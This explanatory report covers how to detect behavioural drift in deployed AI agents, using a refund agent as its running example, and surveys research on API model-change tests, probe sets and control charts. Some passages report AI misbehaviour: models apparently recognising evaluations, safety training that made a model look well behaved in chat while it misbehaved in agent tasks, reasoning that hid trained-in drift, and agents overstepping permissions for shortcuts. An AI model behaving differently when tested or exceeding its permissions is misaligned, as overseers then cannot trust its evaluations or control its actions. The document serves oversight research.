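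The August results came from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, so some of the difference could be due to how the two teams ran the test. But an older model, ChatGPT-4o, scored about the same on both, which makes that explanation less likely.

The researchers also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4's average endorsement of a pseudo-scientific claim rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks on the web, while its average through the API stayed at about 25. The test questions therefore have to reach the model by the same route that the live agent uses.

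An update can also change how much the answers vary. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked five chatbots the same questions every day. In late September 2026, the provider Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface, where the most visible change was a renamed option. The average score Mistral's chatbot gave presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its comments became almost three times as long, and the difference between two runs on the same day shrank from 0.66 to 0.46. The shop should repeat its null test after an update, because the old estimate of the noise may no longer apply.

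### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Even a date-stamped version of a model can change if the provider compresses it to save money or sends requests to a faulty server. Statistical tests can detect these changes without checking whether any answer is right.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing two samples of text. One comes from the API now, and the other from a trusted copy of the model or from the same API at an earlier date. To measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, the test counts the positions at which they contain the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates

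distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same sample match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but an answer from A and one from B match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To find out whether 6 could be chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the samples many times and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least 6.

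With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a range of alterations with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers, warns that the test covers only the sampled prompts and can't certify which model a service runs.

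Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made frequent checks much cheaper by using log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigns to each possible next token. They sent only the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and compared the average log probabilities over time. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

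The team then monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a change. One alarm probably reflected a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that a model's answers have got better or worse. Only 23 per cent of the services available to the team through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

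In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can then make one token much more likely than the other. If an unchanged model picks each token half of the time, the chance of getting the same token ten times in a row is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2 per cent, so ten identical replies are strong evidence of a change. The method needs only the output text and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

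None of these tests covers the refund agent's memory, tools or instructions, and none shows whether its decisions have changed. But they are inexpensive, so the shop can run one every hour and run its full probe set whenever that test raises an alarm.

### How small a change the probes can detect

Probe sets often contain several wordings of each question, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. Suppose the shop's 180 probes consist of 30 refund cases, each in six paraphrases. If the agent gets one paraphrase wrong, it will probably get others in the same group wrong too, so the 180 answers contain less information than 180 independent ones. The design effect measures how much less:

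design effect = 1 + (paraphrases per group − 1) × correlation within groups

With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the 180 probes give as much information as 180 / 3.5, or about 51, independent questions. If the agent gets 90 per cent right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 51), or 4.2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent margin is about 8 points either way. Treating the probes as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and the shop might have reported a margin of 4.

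Adding more paraphrases to each group hardly helps. With twelve per group, the shop would have 360 probes but only as much information as about 55 questions would provide. With 60 groups of six, the same number of probes would provide as much information as about 103 questions.

As in the memory test, comparing the two runs case by case gives a more precise result. Suppose the agent got 162 of the 180 probes right at release and gets 153 right in August. It has lost 15 correct answers and gained 6, a net fall of 9, or 5 percentage points. Ignoring the groups for now, the standard error of the paired change is

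√[(15 + 6) − (15 − 6)² / 180] / 180 = 2.5 percentage points

Comparing only the two totals would give a standard error of 3.5 points. The paired standard error gives a 95 per cent interval of −9.9 to −0.1 points, which looks like a real decline. But the paraphrases also affect the comparison. If the design effect for the change is 2, the standard error rises to 3.6 points and the interval widens to −12 to +2 points, so the fall could be due to chance.

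The shop doesn't need to know the correlation. It can draw 30 groups at random from its 30, allowing repeats, and calculate the change for the groups drawn. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The smallest change that the test will detect 80 per cent of the time, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, is 2.8 standard errors, which here is 10 points. To detect a fall of 5 points equally reliably, the shop would need about four times as many groups. If it had measured no difference at all, it should have reported that it detected no change, but that a change of up to 6 points in either direction was still plausible.

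Frequent testing adds false alarms. At the 5 per cent threshold, weekly runs of an unchanged agent will produce two or three a year on average. The shop can repeat the run after each alarm and act only if the second run also shows a change, though it will then miss more real changes.

### Measuring drift of known strength

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that none of the earlier studies of deployed models stated how small a change it could detect. He tested his set of test questions the way a laboratory tests a scale, by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight.

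The probes covered three tendencies. A set of 180 questions, in 30 groups of six paraphrases, tested whether the model turns down resources or access beyond what its task needs. Kaplan calls this category self-interest. Another 180 tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and the last 35 were harmful requests that it should refuse. A separate language model labelled the answers. On a sample of 60, its labels matched those of reviewers 96 per cent of the time when an answer took a clear position.

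Kaplan used two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no reasoning phase. To create drift of known strength, he trained copies of each on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He compared every copy with one trained only on correct answers, because training on harmless material can also change a model. Training on correct medical answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. The agent at release is still the right comparison, though, for an operator who wants to know whether it has changed since then.

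The null test consisted of running 40 model configurations twice each. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Results for the other two sets of questions were similar.

Most of the noise came from the models being tested rather than from the judge, the model that labelled their answers. When the judge scored 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5 per cent of them, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variation in the main self-interest comparisons. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge. Kaplan argues that the judge's errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but his null test can't show that the judge makes similar errors on two different versions,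 because it compares each model only with itself.

The smallest detectable drift depended on how often a model gave the desired answer at the start. Qwen with reasoning gave the desired self-interest answer about 95 per cent of the time, so its answers varied little and a shift of about 3 points was detectable. Without reasoning, Qwen's threshold was 6.5 to 8 points, and Llama's was 8 to 11. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

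Very low failure rates are even harder to compare. A study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to tell a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent.

### Drift that reasoning hides

The table shows how far each model's self-interest score moved, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
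|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift until 90 per cent of its training answers were harmful. At 75 per cent, Kaplan could say that any drift was probably within 3 points. That bound was correct with reasoning on, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. Measurements of the model's internal activity showed that training had already moved it about 70 per cent of the way towards the fully harmful version.

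A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75 per cent dose, the measured drift was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points with up to 256 tokens (a few sentences) of reasoning. Even meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain.

Kaplan found that the model plotted in its reasoning and then gave an innocent answer in fewer than 2 per cent of replies. He suggests that the training, which contained no written reasoning, mainly changed the answers the model gives without reasoning first, or that reasoning restores the effect of its original safety training. Reasoning also moves the scores of all versions towards the top of the scale, where differences are harder to see, but this can't explain a gap of 30 points.

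Changing a setting can therefore expose hidden drift. If the shop tests its agent at high reasoning effort and later lowers the effort to save money, the live agent may behave in ways the probes never showed. The same can happen when a provider changes a default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026. The shop should run its probes at every reasoning setting the agent might use, and with reasoning off if the model allows it.

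How far the result extends to other models is unknown. Kaplan produced the drift on purpose, with one training run for most doses, and tested chat answers, not agents using tools. He did not test closed models or ordinary provider updates.

He also tried putting 100 harmful medical exchanges in Qwen's context without training. Its self-interest score stayed within 1 point, but it left 55 of 790 probes unanswered, compared with none when the exchanges were correct. The shop should count unanswered probes separately, because dropping them could hide a change. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, past experiences placed in context changed decisions, so the stable score doesn't mean that text in an agent's memory is harmless.

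### What a fixed set of questions misses

A probe set can detect changes only in the behavior it covers, and an overall score can miss even those. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven tendencies at once. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the self-interest score alone fell by about 18. The shop should report results separately for each kind of request, which requires enough probes of each kind.

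A fixed set of test questions may miss rare failures entirely. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one case out of 200, there is about a 41 per cent chance that it will make none in a run of 180 independent questions.

Probes also become outdated. When the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, some of the expected answers become wrong, and when it starts selling furniture, a set of probes about lamps no longer represents its work. New probes may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the shop should run both sets on the same version of the agent before it switches. If the agent scores 90 per cent on the old set and 84 on the new one in the same week, the 6-point gap comes from the change of questions, and the shop should not report it as drift.

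An agent may also learn the answers. Probes can leak into its memory through a careless test run, or into a model's training data if someone publishes them. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by using recent programming problems. The shop can keep a similar probe set in reserve and run it only once or twice a year. If the weekly set's score rises while the reserve set's score stays level, the weekly questions have probably leaked.

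Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In Kaplan's study, two AI judges rated the probes 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. The probes that looked most like tests did not drift more or less than the others, which suggests that recognition did not distort these results. But he did not study a model that deliberately hides drift. He cites an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. He also cites experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a model look well behaved in chat tests while it continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

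The shop can make its test questions harder for the agent to recognise by building them from real requests, with the spelling mistakes left in, and sending them through the same software as live cases. It should also have the agent carry out the whole task in a sandbox, because an agent that says it would refuse a claim may still pay it when it has the payment tool.

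## Detecting change in live work

A probe set covers only the cases the shop thought to include. The refund agent's live traces cover every request it handles, but the requests vary from week to week, so a change in the traces is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent handles 400 requests a day and normally escalates 12 per cent of them to staff, but in May the share rises to 15 per cent. A dashboard will show the rise, but not whether it came from a change in the agent or in the requests.

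### Three kinds of shift

A finished case consists of a task, the agent's actions and an outcome. The probability of any combination is a product of three factors, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(task, actions, outcome) = P(task) × P(actions | task) × P(outcome | task, actions)

Each factor can change while the other two stay the same:

- Different tasks arrive. The shop starts selling furniture, and more customers dispute who caused the damage.
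- The agent acts differently on the same tasks. It used to decide most disputes about missing parcels, and now it passes them to staff.
- The same actions lead to different outcomes. The agent refuses the same returns as before, but a new supervisor overturns more of the refusals.

All three can make the agent's results worse, but only the second is a change in its behaviour. The first can be large. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside software development. An average over all Codex sessions in June therefore covers a different group of users than the same average in January.

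Most of the signals in a trace can move for any of the three reasons.

| Signal | Different tasks | Different behaviour | Different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call mix | More damage claims, so more photograph lookups | Fewer lookups per damage claim | A tool fails more often, so the agent repeats its calls |
| Steps per task | More disputed claims | More steps on the same kind of claim | Extra steps after each tool error |
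| Escalations | More complex cases | The agent passes on cases it used to decide | Staff send more escalated cases back |
| Refusals | More late returns | The agent refuses claims it used to approve | More refused customers complain |
| Reversals | More borderline cases | More wrong decisions | Staff apply a more generous standard |
| Cost | Longer messages to read | More reasoning or tool calls per case | The provider raises its price |

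The shop can separate the first two columns by counting each signal per kind of request. For example, photograph lookups per damage claim are a better measure of the agent than total lookups. For the third column, the shop has to compare outcomes across cases where the agent did the same thing.

Some of these signals shift only briefly after a change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) analysed 7,040 benchmark tasks, run with 20 models, in environments that changed partway through. Models averaged 10.72 tool rounds (turns in which the model calls one or more tools) per task over the three tasks before a change and 12.70 on the first task it affected. The average fell to 11.21 by the fourth affected task, so the increase would barely show in a monthly average. GPT-5.4 showed no increase.

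A new model can also change the tool-call mix without changing much else. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 looked up its earlier records 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times, although both made between 13 and 14 calls per task to the environment. An operator who upgraded would see a large change in the mix but would still have to find out whether the decisions had changed.

### Comparing two periods

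The population stability index (PSI) compares how cases divide into categories in two periods:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of complex requests rises from 28 to 40 per cent, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.12 × ln(0.40/0.28) − 0.12 × ln(0.60/0.72), or 0.065. Under a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 count as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift. This change therefore counts as stable, although it is big enough to raise the agent's escalations by a quarter, as a later example shows. With 400 requests a day, a difference this large would almost never occur by chance, even on a single day.

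The rule can also signal a change when there is none, because it does not account for the number of cases. With ten categories, 50 cases a week and a large baseline, the index averages about 9/50 = 0.18 when nothing has changed. The shop can find a threshold that suits its volume by calculating the index for pairs of ordinary weeks.

The PSI needs categories, which free text doesn't have. A kernel two-sample test works on text directly, using a function called a kernel to measure how similar two pieces of text are. Gao and colleagues' check on APIs is one such test, and it measures similarity by matching tokens. To compare messages by meaning, the shop can use an embedding model to turn each message into a list of numbers, then apply a kernel to those lists.

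The test detects changes in customers' tasks if the shop runs it on their messages. Running it on the agent's replies detects changes in the agent's behaviour only if the shop compares replies to similar requests. With thousands of messages, the test will also detect differences that don't matter, such as Christmas greetings, and it doesn't show what has changed.

### The cumulative-sum chart

A control chart lets evaluators check each day's figure as it arrives. If they only compare one month with another, they will learn too late that the agent changed on the third day.

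The simplest chart raises an alarm when a day's figure is more than three standard deviations above normal. With 400 requests a day and a normal escalation rate of 12 per cent, the standard deviation of the daily rate is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the limit is 16.9 per cent. If the true rate rises to 15 per cent, each day has about a one in seven chance of exceeding the limit, so the alarm takes about seven days on average.

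The chart is slow because it ignores every earlier day. Six days in a row at 15 per cent are strong evidence of a change, but none of them crosses the limit. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) places the monitoring of deployed models in this tradition, which goes back to work by Page in 1954, and describes the aim as controlling false alarms while minimising the delay before a true one. The formula is

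S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the number of standard deviations by which day t's figure exceeds the baseline, and k is an allowance that the shop subtracts every day. The sum starts at 0, and the shop investigates when the sum exceeds a threshold h. While the agent is unchanged, z_t averages zero, so subtracting k tends to bring the sum back towards 0. The "max" stops the sum from going below 0, because a good month could otherwise make it so negative that the shop would miss the start of a bad one.

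This hypothetical example uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 for a rise to 15 per cent. There are normally 48 escalations a day, with a standard deviation of 6.5.

| Day | Escalations out of 400 | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 46 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 62 | 2.15 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 57 | 1.38 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 66 | 2.77 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 55 | 1.08 | 5.38 |

The alarm comes on the fourth day, although no single day reached the 68 escalations that would have triggered the simpler chart. After the change, z averages 1.85, so the sum grows by an average of 1.35 a day and passes 5 in about four days.

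The CUSUM achieves this speed without raising more false alarms. If daily figures follow a bell curve and the shop knows the true baseline, an unchanged agent sets off this CUSUM about once in 930 days and the upper three-sigma limit about once in 740. The CUSUM's speed advantage is larger for small changes. It detects a rise to 13.6 per cent in about ten days, while the daily limit takes about five weeks. The daily limit is slightly faster for a sudden jump to 20 per cent, so the shop can run both. The shop also needs a second sum for decreases, with −z_t in place of z_t, because an agent that stops escalating difficult cases may be more dangerous than one that escalates too many.

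The allowance k determines which size of shift the chart detects fastest. Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection.

Real days vary more than the formula for the standard deviation assumes. If the share of complex requests varies from day to day by about 5 percentage points, the standard deviation of the escalation rate is about 2 points instead of 1.6. A limit calculated from 1.6 would then produce a false alarm about every five months instead of every two years. The shop should therefore estimate the variation from a few months of ordinary days, and compare Mondays with Mondays if weekends change the requests. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classic methods often set the threshold by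 assuming a simple or known baseline distribution, which is impractical for free text. This is less of a problem for daily counts, because the shop can replay its own past days in random order and choose an h that rarely raises an alarm.

Choosing a baseline is harder if the agent learns. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested baselines in simulations of agents that learned from one another. A fixed baseline flagged legitimate learning, while one that moved with recent data missed changes that were slow enough. The shop can keep the baseline fixed and reset it only after someone has reviewed and accepted a change.

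Even a good chart detects little when there are few data points. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several drift detectors in a replay that treated each session as one data point. With false alarms held to 5 per cent, the best configuration detected 6.7 per cent of the changes, hardly better than chance. In a separate test on synthetic data, a CUSUM detected 45 per cent of changes within three turns, and nearly all of them when the changes were larger. A detector that needed to fill a window of 20 values first detected none within three turns.

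Charting correctness takes longer than charting escalations, because the shop has to wait for labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a limited number of human labels with the judgments of a second language model. In its simulation, a question-answering model received increasingly difficult questions, and its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the baseline method.

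### Adjusting for the mix of tasks

The rise from 12 to 15 per cent does not have to come from the agent. Suppose it escalates 5 per cent of simple requests and 30 per cent of complex ones, before and after the rise:

| | Share of requests before | Share of requests after | Escalated before | Escalated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 72% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Complex | 28% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
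| All | 100% | 100% | 12% | 15% |

The CUSUM was right that something had changed, but it was the requests. To remove the effect of the mix, the shop applies the current rates to the old shares:

adjusted rate = sum over kinds of request of (baseline share × current rate)

This gives 0.72 × 5 + 0.28 × 30 = 12 per cent, the same as before. The adjustment can also reveal a change that the overall rate hides. Suppose complex requests fall from 28 to 20 per cent of the total while the agent starts escalating 40 per cent of them instead of 30. The overall rate is still 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 40 = 12 per cent, so the dashboard shows no change, but the adjusted rate rises to 0.72 × 5 + 0.28 × 40 = 14.8 per cent.

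For a daily chart, the shop can calculate how many escalations to expect from that day's mix of simple and complex requests. On a day with 240 simple and 160 complex requests, it expects 0.05 × 240 + 0.30 × 160 = 60, with a standard deviation of √(240 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 160 × 0.30 × 0.70), or 6.7. A count of 62 then gives a z of 0.3, compared with 2.15 on the unadjusted chart. If the sum still climbs after this correction, the mix can't be the reason.

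The correction works only if the shop sorts requests by what the customer sent, not by what the agent did. Suppose the shop counts a request as complex when the agent needs more than eight steps. If the agent starts repeating its checks, more requests will count as complex, and the correction will remove the change the shop wanted to find. If a language model does the sorting, an update to that model can look like a change in the requests. The mix of requests within a category can also change. If the complex requests were about missing parcels in March and broken wardrobes in June, the agent may escalate more of them in June without having changed.

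Many comparisons of live data have no such adjustment. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) compared traces from a production system before and after it received a new control program, using 101 traces from the four days before the change and 246 from afterwards. The paper acknowledges that in the meantime the tasks may have shifted, the user may have adapted and other parts of the system may have improved.

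### False alarms across many charts

If the shop tests 20 signals daily at the 5 per cent threshold, an unchanged agent produces about one false alarm a day, and staff soon stop checking the alarms. With a CUSUM for each signal at h = 5, each signal produces a false alarm every 930 days on average, so the 20 together produce one about every 46 days, or about eight a year.

It is easier to set the alarm threshold, h, by starting from the number of false alarms staff can investigate. If they can investigate four a year, each of the 20 charts can produce one every five years on average. This requires raising h from 5 to about 5.7, which delays detection of the rise to 15 per cent by about half a day. False alarms often come in clusters because some signals are related (a case with more steps also costs more), but their average number stays the same.

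The Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg methods are two standard corrections for a one-off comparison of several measures. With nine measures, the Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5 per cent. The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest rank i at which the i-th smallest p-value is below i × 0.05/9, and counts every result up to that rank as a finding. This allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all findings to 5 per cent.

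The choice of correction for multiple comparisons affected the results in *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a working paper on an agent that conducts job interviews. Human reviewers scored nine aspects of the agent's work over five months. Improvements in five aspects were significant at the ordinary threshold. Four remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and only one, conversation structure, after the Holm correction. Holm suits an operator who will roll back an update because of a single finding. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for choosing which traces to read first.

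Combining all signals into one index also reduces the number of alarms, but it can hide a serious change. After the interview agent's release in April, its combined score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, while the share of interviews with a critical failure rose by 4.7 percentage points.

### What research on agent drift has measured

*Agent Drift* proposes such an index, with 12 components in four groups, including the similarity of outputs, the order of tool calls, agreement between agents and the rate of human intervention. The index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, and its weights make it insensitive to any single component. If the score for the order of tool calls dropped from 1 to 0.4, the index would fall by 0.25 × 0.6 / 3 = 0.05. From a typical starting value of 0.94, it would fall to 0.89, still above the paper's threshold of 0.85 for detectable drift. The index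 also penalises useful change. For example, it would fall if a refund agent learned to check the courier's photograph first, because the order of its tool calls would change.

The median of 73 interactions before detectable drift comes from 847 simulated workflows. The first 20 interactions of each served as the baseline, and the index covers windows of 50. A baseline and one full window take 70 interactions, so 73 is about the earliest median the method could give. Yet the paper also reports that a quarter of the cases appeared by interaction 52, before the first full window after the baseline could have ended. Both the median and the simulated fall in task success from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent depend heavily on the settings of the simulation. An operator can borrow the list of components, but should not schedule checks around the median.

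*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a detector for coding agents that needs no access to the model's weights. It compares each user prompt with short descriptions of good practice and of known mistakes, and warns when the prompt is closer to the mistakes. The paper reports an AUC of 0.92, which means that the detector rated a randomly chosen bad prompt as worse than a randomly chosen good one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

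That figure comes from 100 prompts written for the test. The detector first scored 0.84 on them. Wang then examined its errors, rephrased ten of the misjudged prompts and added the new versions to the list of mistakes, which raised the score on the same 100 prompts to 0.92. The paper calls this an in-set number. Its abstract also gives 0.83 for prompts from real sessions, labelled by an AI judge, but the section on that test says the results will follow.

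The bigger limitation is that the detector analyzes the user's prompts, not the agent's actions. It can detect the first kind of shift, a change in what people ask for, but the detector's score would stay the same if the agent started to handle identical prompts differently. The paper includes no study over time, and the tool's only users were its author and the people in a small private deployment.

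*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean that an agent oversteps its permissions during a single task. In one example, an agent that should draft a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox for background. In simulated environments, the researchers built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut, and collected 25,207 runs from 13 models. The models that completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. For 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was rarely necessary.

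These results do not show change over weeks. When Cao and colleagues repeated the tasks four times, each model's rate varied by less than 2 percentage points, which suggests a constant tendency. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which one of two trial models had shown the behavior at least twice in eight runs. They call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how common the problem is. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models lose their usual assistant manner in long programming sessions, but it too measured change within a session, not over weeks.

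The benchmark does suggest a useful signal, because a program can count calls to tools and records that a task doesn't require. The shop would have to read that count together with the success rate. When the researchers put one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, into a framework that separates planning from execution, overstepping fell from 61 to 8 per cent of runs, but the completion rate among runs that stayed within bounds also fell, from 94 to 23 per cent.

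### Measurements from deployed agents

The simulation, the prompt detector and the permission benchmark do not show how often deployed agents change over weeks or months, or by how much. There are few field measurements, and the two most detailed each come from a single organisation.

Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of her team's use of Claude Code in early 2026. According to Claw Times, the analysis covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. The average number of times the agent read code before editing it fell from 6.6 to 2, which TechRadar described as a shift from "research-first to edit-first" behaviour. Laurenzo said the work had been very consistent, which would rule out a change in the mix of tasks as the cause, but the published figures are not adjusted for task mix. The agent might also need fewer reads per edit as a project moves from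 design to corrections. VibeCodeHQ reported that Laurenzo had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse the logs, so the count is worth checking independently.

Her report also linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning. A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display. If so, the amount of visible reasoning could fall to zero while the agent stayed the same. The number of reads per edit is calculated from tool calls, so the display can't affect it. Anthropic later confirmed that a bug had led to "odd tool choices", among other problems, so the decline in her team's logs coincided with a real change in the product.

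Zhang and Esposito followed Zara, an agent that interviews applicants for the recruitment firm micro1, for longer and with human scores. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. The raw scores were flat, but a stricter reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did. Adjusted for differences between reviewers, the agent's score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

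Much of the movement happened when the firm had released nothing. The largest single step, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the previous release. The researchers used such unexplained movement to estimate how long an evaluation stays useful. If P is the variance of the latest estimate, q the variance that each further week adds and D the size of a change that matters, the uncertainty reaches D after

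weeks = (D² − P) / q

D is 0.20, the value from the April release. The weekly movement had a standard deviation of 0.086, so q, its square, is 0.0074. The forecasts imply a P of about 0.003. The formula (D² − P) / q then gives (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or five weeks. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks, and the estimate depends mostly on the step in May. Without that step, the data are consistent with no unexplained movement. The formula is more useful to the refund shop than the five-week estimate, because the shop can enter its own figures.

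Some of the improvement may have come from a change in who applied. Software jobs rose from 17 to 27 per cent of interviews between March and May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79 per cent for April's postings to 44 per cent for August's. The recordings were not labelled by job type, so the researchers could not adjust for it. They point out that the scores improved mainly in areas where engineers had made changes, which a different group of applicants would not easily explain.

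Support tickets provided a check independent of the reviewers. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which the same users filed through the same system. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changes all tickets equally, such as growth in the number of users. It can't show whether the new applicants were less inclined to complain about interviews in particular. The refund shop could compare complaints about refunds with complaints about late deliveries in the same way.

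Counts of predefined signals can miss a drop in quality. While the firm was testing a new version before release, the reviewer's overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 within weeks. The checklist scores for the same recordings hardly changed, so the checklist did not cover what the reviewer disliked. A team that charts only tool calls, escalations and refusals could miss a similar decline unless someone also reads a random sample of traces and gives each an overall score.

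## Finding the cause of a change and deciding what to do

Suppose a chart of reversed refunds triggers an alarm in June, and an audit finds that a shop's refund agent now decides 70 per cent of disputed requests correctly, down from 81 per cent in March. Between March and June, the shop moved the agent to a newer model, and the agent stored 300 new lessons. If the lessons caused the decline, going back to the old model will hardly help.

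Some causes lie outside the agent, and the shop can check those first. *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (Microsoft, 2026) lists failing tools, a change in the mix of requests, and a new prompt or threshold for the grader.

### Swapping one component at a time

If none of these explains the fall, the shop can replay a fixed sample of June's disputes in a sandbox, using each combination of old and new model and old and new memory:

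| | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 81% | 73% |
| New model | 80% | 70% |

Changing only the model costs 1 point, and changing only the memory costs 8. If the two effects simply added up, the agent would have lost 9 points, but it lost 11. The other 2 points are an interaction:

interaction = both new − new model only − new memory only + both old = 70 − 80 − 73 + 81 = −2

The new lessons do slightly more harm with the new model, perhaps because it follows them more literally. The old agent also scored 81 per cent in March's audit, so June's disputes are probably no harder than March's.

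To choose a repair, the shop should compare how each option would change the current agent's score. Restoring the old memory would raise the score from 70 to 80 per cent, while restoring the old model would raise it only to 73.

With 500 disputes in each of the four cells, the memory's 8-point effect has a margin of error of about 5 points. The 2-point interaction has a margin of about 7 points because it combines the noise of all four scores, so it could easily be chance. Detecting an interaction that small would take about 14,000 disputes per cell. Replaying the same disputes in every cell, as here, usually reduces both the margins of error and the number of disputes needed.

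The shop should also run each combination more than once. In *ACED-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents gather and use causal evidence, GPT-6.1 Sol fixed 50 per cent of the problems in its first run, then 35 and 46 per cent in two repeats under the same conditions. A shop that had edited the instructions before the second run might have blamed the edit for the 15-point fall.

The instructions, the tools and the sample of tasks can also change, which makes five components and 2⁵ = 32 combinations of old and new. Twelve runs are enough to answer most practical questions: one with everything old, one with everything new, five with a single new component and five with a single old one. The runs with a single new component show the effect of each change by itself, and those with a single old component show what the shop would recover by reversing that change.

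The software around the model, called the harness, can matter as much as the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on a set of programming tasks when only the harness changed. In another example, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

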